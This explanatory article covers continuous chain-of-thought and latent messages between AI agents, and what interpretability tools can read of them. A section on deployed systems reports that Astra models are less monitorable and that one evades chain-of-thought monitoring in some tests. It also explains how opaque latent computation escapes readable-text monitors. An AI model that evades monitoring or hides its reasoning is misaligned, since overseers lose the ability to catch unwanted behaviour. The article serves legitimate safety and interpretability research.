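# What interpretability findings on continuous chain-of-thought suggest about latent messages between AI agents

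## What are continuous thoughts and latent messages, and what would it mean to read them?

A language model usually works through a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, which it takes back in as input before giving its answer. People can read these steps too, and AI companies rely on that to catch unwanted behaviour. Some newer models instead feed an internal vector, a list of numbers, back into themselves where a word would otherwise go. Researchers call such a vector a *continuous thought*, and a model that learns to reason this way a *latent reasoning model*. Models that work together can also pass vectors to one another instead of text, as *latent messages*.

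Interpretability research, which studies what neural networks compute internally, has examined continuous thoughts mostly in two small models, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama. Direct evidence on latent messages comes mostly from open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. How far findings about continuous thoughts apply to latent messages depends on how a model produces these vectors and uses them as input.

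### From tokens to the key-value cache

Language models split text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table gives each token x an *embedding* e(x), a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2). A *transformer*, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using *attention* to draw in information from earlier positions. The vectors the layers produce are called *hidden states*. The most important one for latent reasoning is $h_t$, the top layer's output at position t.

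To predict the next token, the model multiplies $h_t$ by an *output matrix* W, which holds one row for every token in the vocabulary. That gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W h_t)$$

The model picks one token, looks up its embedding and starts again at the bottom layer.

A transformer keeps earlier computation available by storing vectors, called keys and values, at every layer for each position it has processed. Later positions attend to these vectors, which together form the *key-value cache*. At each layer, a position can attend only to what earlier positions stored at that same layer, so information moves to later positions and higher layers. The only information that returns from the top layer to the bottom is the identity of the token the model picked. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens to choose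 from, so that choice conveys at most 16 bits. A vector of 768 numbers at 16 bits each can hold more than 12,000 bits, though a model need not use all of that capacity.

### The continuous-thought loop

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, took out the narrow step. In their method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), the model uses $h_t$ directly as its next input, without choosing a token. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the loop in a general form:

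$$e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

Here $e_{t+1}$ is the vector that enters the bottom layer at the next position. In Coconut, g leaves the hidden state unchanged, but in other models g is a small trained network.

A Coconut run begins with the question in ordinary tokens, followed by a special marker that switches the model into latent mode. The hidden state at the marker becomes the first continuous thought. The transformer processes it as if it were an embedding, attends to the question through the cache, and produces another hidden state, which becomes the next thought. After a set number of rounds, often six, a closing marker returns the model to text and it writes its answer. Hao and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide when to stop, but kept the fixed count because the two worked about equally well.

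A pretrained model has never had its own top-layer states as input, and no dataset contains correct continuous thoughts for it to imitate. Coconut therefore trains the model in stages. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) includes a word problem in which Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution has three steps, 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The model first trains on the whole solution in text. Then one or more continuous thoughts replace the first step, and the model learns to write the remaining steps and the answer. Each further stage replaces another step, until no written steps remain. The training error is calculated only on the remaining text, but it can flow back through the thoughts because the loop contains no discrete choice to block it.

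Hao and colleagues point out that this objective trains a thought to help the model predict what comes later, not to encode the step it replaced. If 30 turns up in Carmen's first thought, that is because the number helped the model predict what followed.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, blamed the staged curriculum for Coconut's weak arithmetic, arguing that models forget as they move from stage to stage. They replaced it with self-distillation, in which a single network learns two tasks together. In the teacher task it sees the question and learns to write the steps and the answer. In the student task it sees the same question, produces continuous thoughts, and learns to write the answer alone. The full objective is a weighted sum:

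$$L = \alpha L_{\text{teacher}} + \beta L_{\text{student}} + \gamma L_{\text{KD}}$$

The last term links the two tasks at one position, the colon in "The answer is:". It is the absolute difference between the teacher's and the student's hidden states there, averaged over all layers, and it moves only the student's states towards the teacher's. The idea is that written steps shift the hidden state just before the answer, so a student that reproduces the shift gets the same benefit without writing the steps. Shen and colleagues leave the final written step out of the training data because the teacher could otherwise copy the result from it. Their g is a two-layer network followed by a normalisation.

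CODI doesn't give the individual thoughts their own targets either, because the loss that Shen and colleagues define applies only to the position before the answer. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which extends both methods to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, instead describes CODI as aligning hidden states "at specific reasoning steps".

GPT-2 trained with CODI got 43.7% right on GSM8k, a set of grade-school word problems. It scored 44.1% with written steps, 34.1% with Coconut and 19.1% when it had to answer immediately. On Llama 1B, CODI fell further behind written steps, scoring 55.6% against 61.6%. Coconut seems to scale worse. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Llama 1B with Coconut, it scored 35.7%, well below a published result of 45.3% and not far above the 30.1% they measured when it answered immediately.

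### Latent messages

A latent message is a continuous representation that one agent passes to another without turning it into text. An agent here is a model with its own part in a shared task. The message may consist of mixed embeddings, hidden states or a key-value cache. The idea is older than Coconut. Hao and colleagues' Coconut paper cites 2023 work by Pham and colleagues on agents that communicate in continuous space.

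Latent messages are comparable to continuous thoughts because transformers both produce and process them. A message enters the receiver either in place of an embedding or through the cache, and a continuous thought affects later steps by the same two routes. A tool that accepts hidden states will therefore run on a message made of hidden states, but it is less certain that the output will mean anything. This is because training fits a continuous thought to the network that will use it, while a message may reach a network that has had no such training.

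Continuous thoughts and latent messages also both make AI systems harder to oversee, because people can't read them directly. In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research asks companies to disclose both. It adapts a measure from Google DeepMind researchers called *opaque serial depth*, which is the length of the longest run of computation that never passes through readable text. For a model that reasons in writing, this is the depth of a single pass through its layers, however much it writes. For Coconut, it is that depth multiplied by the number of continuous thoughts. For a group of agents that exchange opaque states, it depends on the longest chain of such states running through the group.

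### Tools for reading a vector

The *logit lens* applies the output matrix to a hidden state and lists the tokens that score highest. A latent reasoning model skips this calculation while it reasons, but anyone who has the weights can do it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did this for Carmen's puzzles on a GPT-2 trained with Coconut. The top token was 30 at one latent position, 40 at a later one and 70 at the last, matching the three results in the written solution. At a position between the 30 and the 40, the ten highest-scoring tokens included "whereas" and "plus". These could reflect the coming addition or be noise, and the logit lens can't show which.

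A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from hidden states. For example, a researcher could collect states from thousands of word problems, label each by whether the running total exceeds 50, and train a classifier on half of them. If the classifier then labels the other half correctly, the states contain that information. Probes can find patterns that don't correspond to any single token, but only for properties someone thought to label. A flexible classifier can also compute part of the property itself instead of reading it from the states. Aswal and colleagues guard against this by running their readouts on a plain GPT-2 with no latent training, to see how much of a pattern still appears.

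*Activation patching* changes the state instead of inspecting it. If Carmen had solved 5 crosswords the answer would be 90, so a researcher can run that version, insert the thoughts from the 3-crossword run, and see whether the answer moves towards 70. Aswal and colleagues put a number on such movement with three runs: a clean one, a corrupted one on a problem with a different answer, and a patched one, which is the corrupted run with one clean state inserted. They then compute

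$$\text{IE} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a run's output probabilities lie from those of the clean run. A value of 1 means that the patch fully restored the clean output and 0 means that it restored nothing. A negative value means that it made things worse.

Newer methods aim to produce whole sentences. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes one example, Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which turn a hidden state into a description and then try to rebuild the state from that description.

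### Decodable, used, completely read

"Researchers can read this vector" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Information is *decodable* from a state if a tool can extract it. The logit lens and probes test this. But the model may not use the decodable information to produce its answer. It has the question in its cache throughout, so a thought may well repeat the numbers 10 and 3 while the model gets the answer by attending to the question itself.

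A state is *used* if the model's behaviour depends on it, which can be tested by patching the state or removing it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut latent reasoning short and check whether the answer changes, and they argue that researchers should do this before interpreting any thought. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one because, as Aswal and colleagues note, networks often have several circuits for the same behaviour, and a backup may take over when the thoughts are removed. A model can also use a state that nobody can decode, so a patch may change the answer without anyone being able to say what in the vector caused the change.

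A state is *completely read* if nothing that matters in it remains unread. Safety monitoring would ideally establish this, but it is by far the hardest to show because it requires showing that nothing important was missed. The logit lens illustrates the difficulty. For three of the four combinations of method and base model that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained on arithmetic, ten tokens cover at least 90% of the probability in the median case. For CODI on Llama 1B, it takes 5,000 tokens to cover as much, so a ten-token readout leaves most of the list unexamined. Even where ten tokens do cover that much, they give only a ranking of words, not everything a later layer could extract from the vector.

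### What deployed systems do

As of December 2026, no company has publicly said that a deployed frontier model reasons in continuous thoughts instead of text, or that its agents exchange latent messages. The nearest known case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, an anonymous source told *The Information* that Astra uses "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the recurrence but replied that the depth of the model's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

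A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer network that runs its two middle layers three times, for eight layers' worth of processing. The model then writes a token as usual, so the loop lengthens the hidden computation between written tokens, whereas Coconut replaces the written tokens. Several critics interviewed or quoted in Kahn's (2026) *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* worried less about Astra's own legibility than about other companies taking the technique further.

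Astra's written reasoning is nonetheless a poorer guide to its behaviour than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Sources disagree about the cause. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI was confident that architectural changes were not responsible. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, points to reasoning that increasingly blends with supervised communication, models' growing control over their own reasoning, and their greater ability without written steps. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear, but finds the public evidence consistent with greater depth contributing significantly. In November, Inc. Russia reported that an OpenAI study listed architectural decisions among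 the factors, though this is a second-hand account. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question, because extra depth would itself make a model more able without written steps.

OpenAI still depends on the text for monitoring. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes monitoring reasoning and actions in all internal deployments that use tools. The system card for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

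Far less is public about what passes between agents. Redwood Research wants companies to state whether their agents communicate in latents, store shared memories as latents, or receive parts of one another's key-value caches. Publishing opaque serial depth would not reveal this, because agents could communicate a good deal through shared parts of a cache while adding little to the depth.

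## Can one continuous thought hold several reasoning paths?

When a model reasons in text, every word it writes commits it to one next step, but a single continuous thought vector could in principle carry several competing next steps. Researchers call this *superposition*, though in interpretability the word more often means packing many features into few dimensions. If continuous thoughts do work this way, anyone reading them has to recover a set of candidate steps from each vector instead of a single step.

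### The observation in Coconut

The hypothesis comes from a test that Hao and colleagues ran on GPT-2 with ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they built. Each puzzle gives statements about invented categories, such as "every yumpus is a rempus", and asks which of two categories a named individual belongs to. The statements form a directed graph with categories as nodes, and the model has to find a chain of edges from the individual to one of the two targets. Many edges don't lead to the answer, so a model that commits to a wrong edge early can fail to reach it.

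Hao and colleagues made the model switch back to words after a set number of continuous thoughts and recorded the probability of each category it might name next. In one puzzle about someone called Alex, four categories were one step away. After one thought, "lempus" led with a probability of 0.33. After two thoughts, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which is reached through a different first step, "grimpus". Hao and colleagues interpreted this as breadth-first search, an algorithm that examines every node one step away before moving on to those two steps away. Across the test set, the probability was spread fairly widely across the top three candidates after the first thought and less widely after the second. The probabilities also distinguished right nodes from wrong ones better near the ends of the graph, which would explain why it helps to delay choosing a path.

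This evidence is indirect. Any language model, including one that reasons in text, spreads its probability over several words when the context leaves more than one plausible. Breadth-first search requires the vector to hold the candidates and the next pass to extend each of them. A model could produce the same numbers if it was undecided after the first thought and then worked out the answer from the question during the second. The accuracy results are also inconclusive. Coconut scored 97.0% on ProsQA, against 77.5% for written steps, but a version with fixed filler tokens in place of the thoughts scored 96.6%.

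### A transformer that searches in parallel

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with Coconut, proved that a transformer can carry out such a search. The proof specifies the weights of a two-layer transformer directly instead of training one. The network receives a directed graph, a starting node called the root, and two candidate destinations, exactly one of which can be reached from the root. The prompt lists each edge as three tokens (the source node, the target node and an edge marker), then gives the two candidates and the root.

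Every node has its own token, and the proof assumes that the token embeddings are *orthonormal*. This means each has length 1 and they all lie at right angles, so the dot product of an embedding with itself is 1 and with any other embedding is 0. If $V_c$ is the set of nodes within c steps of the root, including the root itself, and $u_v$ is the embedding of node v, then the thought after c steps is

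$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

The network adds up the embeddings of every node it has reached so far and scales the sum to length 1. The starting vector $t_0$ is the root's embedding.

The first layer gathers the two nodes of each edge at that edge's marker. One attention head attends two positions back and copies the source node, while another attends one position back and copies the target. The copies go into separate parts of the marker's vector, so later computation can distinguish them.

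The second layer searches by comparing the current thought with the source node stored at each edge marker. The dot product is positive if the thought contains that source and zero if it doesn't, so nearly all the attention goes to edges that leave nodes already reached. The layer then adds the targets of all those edges to the thought in one pass, however many there are.

Attention is never exactly zero, so this step also adds small amounts of irrelevant nodes, and it gives the relevant ones unequal weights. The feed-forward part of the layer removes every node whose weight falls below a threshold and sets the remaining weights to the same value. Normalisation then scales the vector back to length 1, giving $t_{c+1}$.

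To answer, the network adds both candidates' embeddings to the last thought. The reachable candidate is already in that thought, so it gets twice the weight of the other.

The number of thoughts needed depends only on distance. A graph's diameter D is the length of the shortest route between the two connected nodes that are farthest apart, so after D thoughts the vector contains every node the root can reach. Zhu and colleagues compare this with the best known result for a fixed-depth transformer that reasons in text, which needs on the order of n² steps for a graph of n nodes. For 100 nodes and a diameter of 5, that means 5 thoughts instead of about 10,000 written tokens, up to a constant factor.

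The gap may be smaller than it looks, because n² steps are known to be enough for written reasoning, but nobody has shown that it needs that many. Zhu and colleagues leave the question open. Their faster network must also be wide, since orthonormal embeddings require at least one dimension per token in the vocabulary. Written reasoning also has strengths. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) points out that choosing tokens at random lets a model do approximate counting and sampling.

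### A worked example

An example graph has seven nodes, A to G, and six edges: A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D, C→E and F→G. The root is A, and the question is whether it can reach E or G. Because the seven node embeddings are orthonormal, each node can have its own coordinate, and a thought's entry at that coordinate is its dot product with the node's embedding.

| Node | $t_0$ | $t_1$ | Second step, before clean-up | $t_2$ |
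|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.447 |
| B | 0 | 0.577 | 0.693 | 0.447 |
| C | 0 | 0.577 | 0.693 | 0.447 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.231 | 0.447 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0.115 | 0.447 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first step, the network attends to the two edges that leave A and adds B and C. A, B and C then have equal weights of 1/√3, or 0.577, in a vector of length 1. In the second step, five edges leave the nodes already reached, and each receives a fifth of the attention. Two edges lead to D and one to E, so D gets twice as much as E. The clean-up then makes the weights equal, at 1/√5, or 0.447, for all five nodes. When the network adds the candidates and rescales, E scores 0.632 and G scores 0.316, so it answers E.

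A model reasoning in text would have had to pick B or C after the first step. If it picked B, it would reach only D and have to backtrack to find E.

Someone who has the embeddings can read the superposition $t_2$ by taking its dot product with each node's embedding. Five of the products are 0.447 and two are zero, which gives the complete list of nodes reached. In this construction the output matrix consists of the same embeddings, so the logit lens performs exactly this calculation.

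A thought in this construction holds the nodes that several paths have reached, but not the paths themselves. For example, $t_2$ doesn't show whether the search reached D through B or through C, and an extra edge from B to E would leave the vector unchanged. A reader could work out the possible routes from the edges in the prompt and the order in which nodes appear across the thoughts.

### How training on one path could preserve the others

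The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. There is reason to doubt that it would, because the training data show one correct path per problem and no alternatives. In a follow-up paper, *Emergence of Superposition*, the same team (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed how a simplified version of the network changes during training.

Their analysis follows a single number, μ, which measures how strongly a thought attends to edges whose source it contains. If $\lambda_v$ is the weight of node v in the current thought (zero if v is absent), its weight in the next one is

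$$\beta_v = \lambda_v + \mu \sum_{u \to v} \lambda_u$$

where the sum covers every node u with an edge to v. At μ = 0 the search doesn't advance. As μ grows, new nodes enter, but nodes with many incoming edges pull ahead of the rest. In the example, D pulls ahead of E, although E is the right answer.

Training adjusts μ according to a simple difference:

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} \propto d_\star - F(\mu)$$

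Here $d_\star$ is the number of edges that lead from nodes already reached to the next node on the demonstrated path. $F(\mu)$ is the same count averaged over the nodes the model currently predicts, weighted by their probabilities. $F(\mu)$ rises with $\mu$ because a larger $\mu$ shifts probability towards nodes with higher counts. If some other node has a higher count than the demonstrated one, $F(\mu)$ reaches $d_\star$ at a finite $\mu$, and $\mu$ stops growing.

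Suppose the model trained only on the example graph and the demonstrated path A→C→E, with the node names shuffled each time. E has one incoming edge from the nodes already reached, and D has two. Solving the equation for the second step gives μ ≈ 1.15, at which the model assigns D a probability of 23% and E 12%. At μ = 10, it would assign D almost 99% and E, the correct branch, only 0.3%.

However, μ grows without limit if the demonstrated node is the best connected. It also does so when training rewards the model for naming any reachable node, because stronger attention to the right edges always increases that reward. So in this model, rewarding all the branches can leave them less balanced than demonstrating one of them.

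To simplify the analysis, Zhu and colleagues assume that the first layer has already learned to copy edges and that earlier thoughts are already evenly weighted superpositions, and they replace softmax attention with a linear form. For their experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on part of ProsQA, and it reached 96.2% accuracy. As a stand-in for μ, they tracked how much more strongly the model attended to edges leaving the most recently reached nodes than to other edges. During the first stage of training, this difference rose and then levelled off at around 60, but it kept rising when they rewarded any reachable node. That fits the prediction about μ, though a bounded value doesn't by itself show that the branches kept similar weights.

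Trained networks may not weight the paths in a thought evenly. For *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu and colleagues trained similar two-layer networks and measured the dot products between thoughts and node embeddings. At the fourth step, the node on the demonstrated path averaged between 9.0 and 9.6 across three runs. All nodes exactly four steps away averaged about 2.2, and unreachable nodes scored slightly below zero. A reader would see one strong candidate and weaker ones behind it, rather than the evenly weighted list in the worked example. Researchers dispute whether larger, pretrained models do anything similar.

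### How many candidates can a reader separate?

The worked example is easy to read because each token has its own dimension. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and only 768 dimensions, so its embeddings have to overlap, and tokens that aren't in a mixture will still get non-zero scores.

As a rough estimate, if embeddings pointed in random directions, a token missing from the mixture would typically score about 1/√768, or 0.036, above or below zero. A token in an even mixture of k candidates would score about 1/√k. With five candidates that is 0.447, which stands out. But among 50,000 tokens, the highest accidental score would be around 0.17, and the scores of real candidates fall to that level once there are about 35 of them. A reader who knows the question does better, because a ProsQA graph has only about 23 nodes, which leaves far fewer chances of a false match.

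Better decoders than dot products exist, but every decoder has a limit. *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2026) shows that reliably recovering B states out of v possible ones requires, in the worst case, a width at least proportional to B log(v/B). When v is much larger than B, doubling B therefore nearly doubles the minimum width.

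They also tested how crowding affects a model's own performance. Their method, CoT2, builds each thought as an average of token embeddings, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. The task is to put a plus or minus sign before each number in a list to get the smallest total that isn't negative. For 2, 1 and 4 the answer is 1, from −2 − 1 + 4. Training directly specifies which running totals each thought should superpose. When every path is included, the first thought should be the average of the embeddings for 2 and −2, and the second the average of those for −3, −1, 1 and 3.

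With four numbers there are 16 ways to choose the signs. Gozeten and colleagues trained two-layer transformers of three widths to follow 1, 4, 8 or all 16 of them, and measured how often the final answer was right:

| Embedding width | 1 path | 4 paths | 8 paths | 16 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55.5% | 64.2% | 67.4% | 55.3% |
| 24 | 70.4% | 88.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| 32 | 84.9% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% |

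Following all the paths worked best at width 24, but no better than following one at width 16. This is probably because the model has to separate the candidates in its own thoughts, and crowding makes that harder for the model as well as for an outside reader. So there is some limit to how crowded a thought can be and still be useful. Outsiders may still be unable to read everything the model can, because a trained model may store candidates in directions they don't know about.

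Parallel search also requires the model to process the candidates without letting them interfere. Gozeten and colleagues state this as an assumption for their theory. If a thought mixes tokens $e_j$ with weights $\alpha_j$, the model's output must be the same mixture of the outputs it would give for each token alone:

$$p\Big(\cdot \,\Big|\, \sum_j \alpha_j e_j\Big) = \sum_j \alpha_j \, p(\cdot \mid e_j)$$

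Under this assumption, a chain whose thoughts each average K sampled tokens estimates the distribution of final answers about as well as K separate written chains. The assumption suits the sign task, where each running total evolves independently of the others. It doesn't hold for transformers in general, because their layers are nonlinear and a mixture can produce outputs that none of its components would produce alone.

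The thoughts of Coconut-style models also differ from these mixtures in where they lie. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, compared top-layer hidden states with token embeddings in a one-billion-parameter Llama and found that the two occupy clearly different regions. They also found that the embeddings of several language models vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so a model has less room to keep tokens apart than its width suggests. When a vocabulary is larger than the width, many different weighted sums of embeddings can produce the same vector, and a reader can't identify the right one without a further assumption, such as that only a few tokens are involved.

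Whether a thought holds several candidates in superposition therefore doesn't determine how easy it is to read. A thought that mixes ten candidates along known directions may be easy to read, while one that holds a single step in an unfamiliar code may be unreadable with the logit lens. Deng and colleagues designed their method, Latent-SFT, to avoid unfamiliar codes. It turns each hidden state into probabilities over the vocabulary and trains the model to reason with the corresponding average of token embeddings. Like CoT2, it produces an explicit list of token weights at every step, which developers could log and inspect. With Coconut and CODI, a reader has to infer the list, if there is one.

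## Do trained models in fact follow several paths at once?

The theory shows that a continuous thought can carry several candidate steps at once, but most latent reasoning models start from a pretrained language model that learned to write one word at a time. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) looked for this superposition in three settings: pretrained models that receive mixed embeddings without further training, pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut, and small models trained from scratch to reason in continuous thoughts. It found signs of it only in the models trained from scratch.

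They define a model as reasoning in superposition if its hidden state encodes "in token space" a distribution over several candidate continuations, so the candidates have to show up as tokens under the logit lens.

### Mixed embeddings in a pretrained model

*Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to give a pretrained model a superposition without further training. As in CoT2, the next input is an average of token embeddings, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. The paper presents this as a shortcut for a much larger calculation, in which the model would follow every possible written chain and add up the resulting answer probabilities. Like the theory behind CoT2, the shortcut depends on the model processing each component of the mixture without interference from the others.

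Zhang and colleagues reported that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, averaged 86.3% on four maths and science benchmarks with Soft Thinking and 83.8% with written reasoning. Soft Thinking also used 11.6% fewer tokens. Two other groups did not reproduce the gain in accuracy. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, measured 80.1% for Soft Thinking and 82.4% for written reasoning with the same model on eight benchmarks, and Soft Thinking trailed by more on two other models. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found Soft Thinking about a point worse on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, though its output was up to 12% shorter.

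To see what happened to the mixtures inside QwQ-32B, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied the logit lens at five depths, once every 50 steps, and calculated the entropy of the resulting token probabilities. Entropy is high when probability is spread over many tokens, so it should stay higher under Soft Thinking if the model keeps alternatives open. The entropy profiles for Soft Thinking and written reasoning were nearly identical. Because the content of the two runs might have diverged, they also replaced a single mixture with the embedding of its most probable token. The hidden states barely changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

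That similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the mixtures contained little besides their top token, and replacing such a mixture with that token hardly changes the input. The average entropy of the weights was 0.18 nats, about the same as for a mixture of 95% one token and 5% another.

More even mixtures make a better test. Wu and colleagues chose steps at which the two leading tokens would lead QwQ-32B to different continuations, and set their weights to 60% and 40%. In the first two or three layers, the logit lens showed tokens associated with both continuations. Deeper in the network, the continuation of the 60% token dominated. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave 3, 10 or 15 tokens equal weights, but by the middle layers the states closely resembled those for the top token alone.

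Wu and colleagues also found that Soft Thinking's reasoning closely followed the text the model would write if it always chose its most probable token. Adding random noise to the weights raised its accuracy. Both results fit a model that follows one path at a time and sometimes benefits from trying a less obvious one.

### Why pretrained models settle on one token

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues blame pretraining, which rewards a model for committing to a single next token. They tested this on Pythia-1B, a model with public snapshots from throughout its training. They mixed randomly chosen tokens in equal amounts and measured the entropy of the model's output. The entropy started near its maximum and fell gradually during training, however many tokens they mixed. This is weak evidence that the model discards parts of a mixture, because an untrained network gives high-entropy output for almost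 any input and training is meant to sharpen predictions.

Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, used a measure that avoids this problem. Let h(1) be the hidden state when the input is token A, h(0) the state when it is token B, and h(w) the state for a mixture with weight w on A. The recovered weight is

$$\alpha(w) = \frac{\langle h(w) - h(0),\; h(1) - h(0) \rangle}{\lVert h(1) - h(0) \rVert^2}$$

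which gives the position of the mixture's state along the line from B to A. A network that preserves mixtures has α(w) = w. Backour's summary score is 1 for such a network and 0 for one that jumps from B to A at the halfway point.

At the last layer, the score fell from 0.63 for a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters to 0.13 for one with 27 billion. Untrained networks with the same architectures scored 0.82 and 0.61. The architecture therefore distorts mixtures somewhat, and training adds further distortion that generally grows with model size. In one demonstration, Backour blended the embeddings of a red, a green and a blue thing, such as blood, grass and sky, with half the weight on the red one. When asked for the colour, the model answered "red" with an average probability of 99.5% instead of 50%.

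Backour also shows that feeding probabilities back repeatedly can destroy a mixture even if the transformer itself preserves it perfectly. Let u be the balance between two tokens, from −1 (all B) through 0 (even) to +1 (all A). Let L be half the difference between the log-odds that the two branches assign to the next pair of tokens, so that L is large when the branches favour different continuations. If neither token has an overall advantage, then

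$$u_{t+1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{L\,u_t}{2}\right)$$

When L is above 2, one token's small lead over the other grows. At L = 4, a 55/45 mixture becomes 82/18 after three steps and 97/3 after five. When L is below 2, the lead shrinks. At L = 1, mixtures of 70/30 and 30/70 both come within 3 points of an even split after three steps, making it hard to tell which token was ahead. L was mostly above 2 in Qwen3.5-4B and a small Gemma 4 model. This loop affects methods that turn each state into token probabilities before feeding it back. Coconut skips that step, so this argument doesn't establish what its thoughts contain.

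### Coconut without its thoughts

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used Coconut to fine-tune GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models on ProsQA, a set of puzzles that Hao and colleagues designed to require search. They then removed every continuous thought and checked which of the two candidate answers had the higher probability under each model.

| Model | Written steps | Coconut | Coconut, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
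| GPT-2 (124M) | 85.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most 1.0 point. Logit lens results suggested why. In the GPT-2 trained on written steps, the next node on the path had the highest probability until the last step, when the final answer did. In the Coconut model, the final answer had the highest probability from the start. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the model finds the answer while it processes the question and then copies it from thought to thought. There may be a few exceptions, since GPT-2 got 17 of 500 test problems right only when it had its thoughts.

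Dilgren and Wiegreffe reached the same conclusion with a different test. They inserted the closing marker after zero to five thoughts instead of the usual six, and recorded when the answer stopped changing. On ProsQA and PrOntoQA, an older set of logic puzzles with fewer false trails, Coconut's answers were almost always settled before the first thought, and CODI's needed at most 4% of the thoughts on average. Models that reasoned in text needed 47% to 98% of their steps. On GSM8k's word problems, however, the latent models needed between 23% and 69% of their thoughts on average.

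The model could have become more certain of its answer without changing it, so they also replaced each thought with the average thought at that position. This removes anything specific to the problem while leaving the model with a plausible input. Accuracy on the logic puzzles changed by 0.2 points or less, but on GSM8k it fell by 5.8 to 31.5 points.

These results offer another explanation for the search-like probabilities in the original Coconut paper. Hao and colleagues showed the probability narrowing towards a leading node, but not which node that was. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, it was the final answer, so the model may have been growing more confident in an answer it already had. They also point out that in the example about Alex, Hao and colleagues had the model continue with written steps, as it had learned to do in training. The model named intermediate nodes in those steps,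 but this doesn't show that it needed them to answer. Aswal and colleagues examine such patterns further with a control model that has thought positions but no feedback.

The puzzles may be too easy to require continuous thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that every PrOntoQA problem can be solved by choosing, at each fork, the category with the most branches. A model can identify that category by counting how often each name appears. ProsQA has more wrong paths, but GPT-2's 12 layers may be enough to search the graph while reading the question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe leave that possibility open, so parallel search could still take place in the hidden states of the question tokens.

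If the thoughts contribute nothing on these puzzles, Coconut's high scores need another explanation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suspected the training data. Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, while the usual direct-answer baseline sees only questions and answers. They therefore trained models that could work in three modes (direct answers, written steps and continuous thoughts) on the same data. On ProsQA, this nearly eliminated the advantage of thoughts over direct answers:

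| Method and base model | Direct, trained separately | Latent, trained separately | Direct, trained jointly | Latent, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 76.0% | 98.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 76.0% | 81.6% | 79.8% | 80.0% |
| Coconut, Llama 1B | 87.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CODI, Llama 1B | 87.8% | 99.0% | 96.8% | 96.4% |

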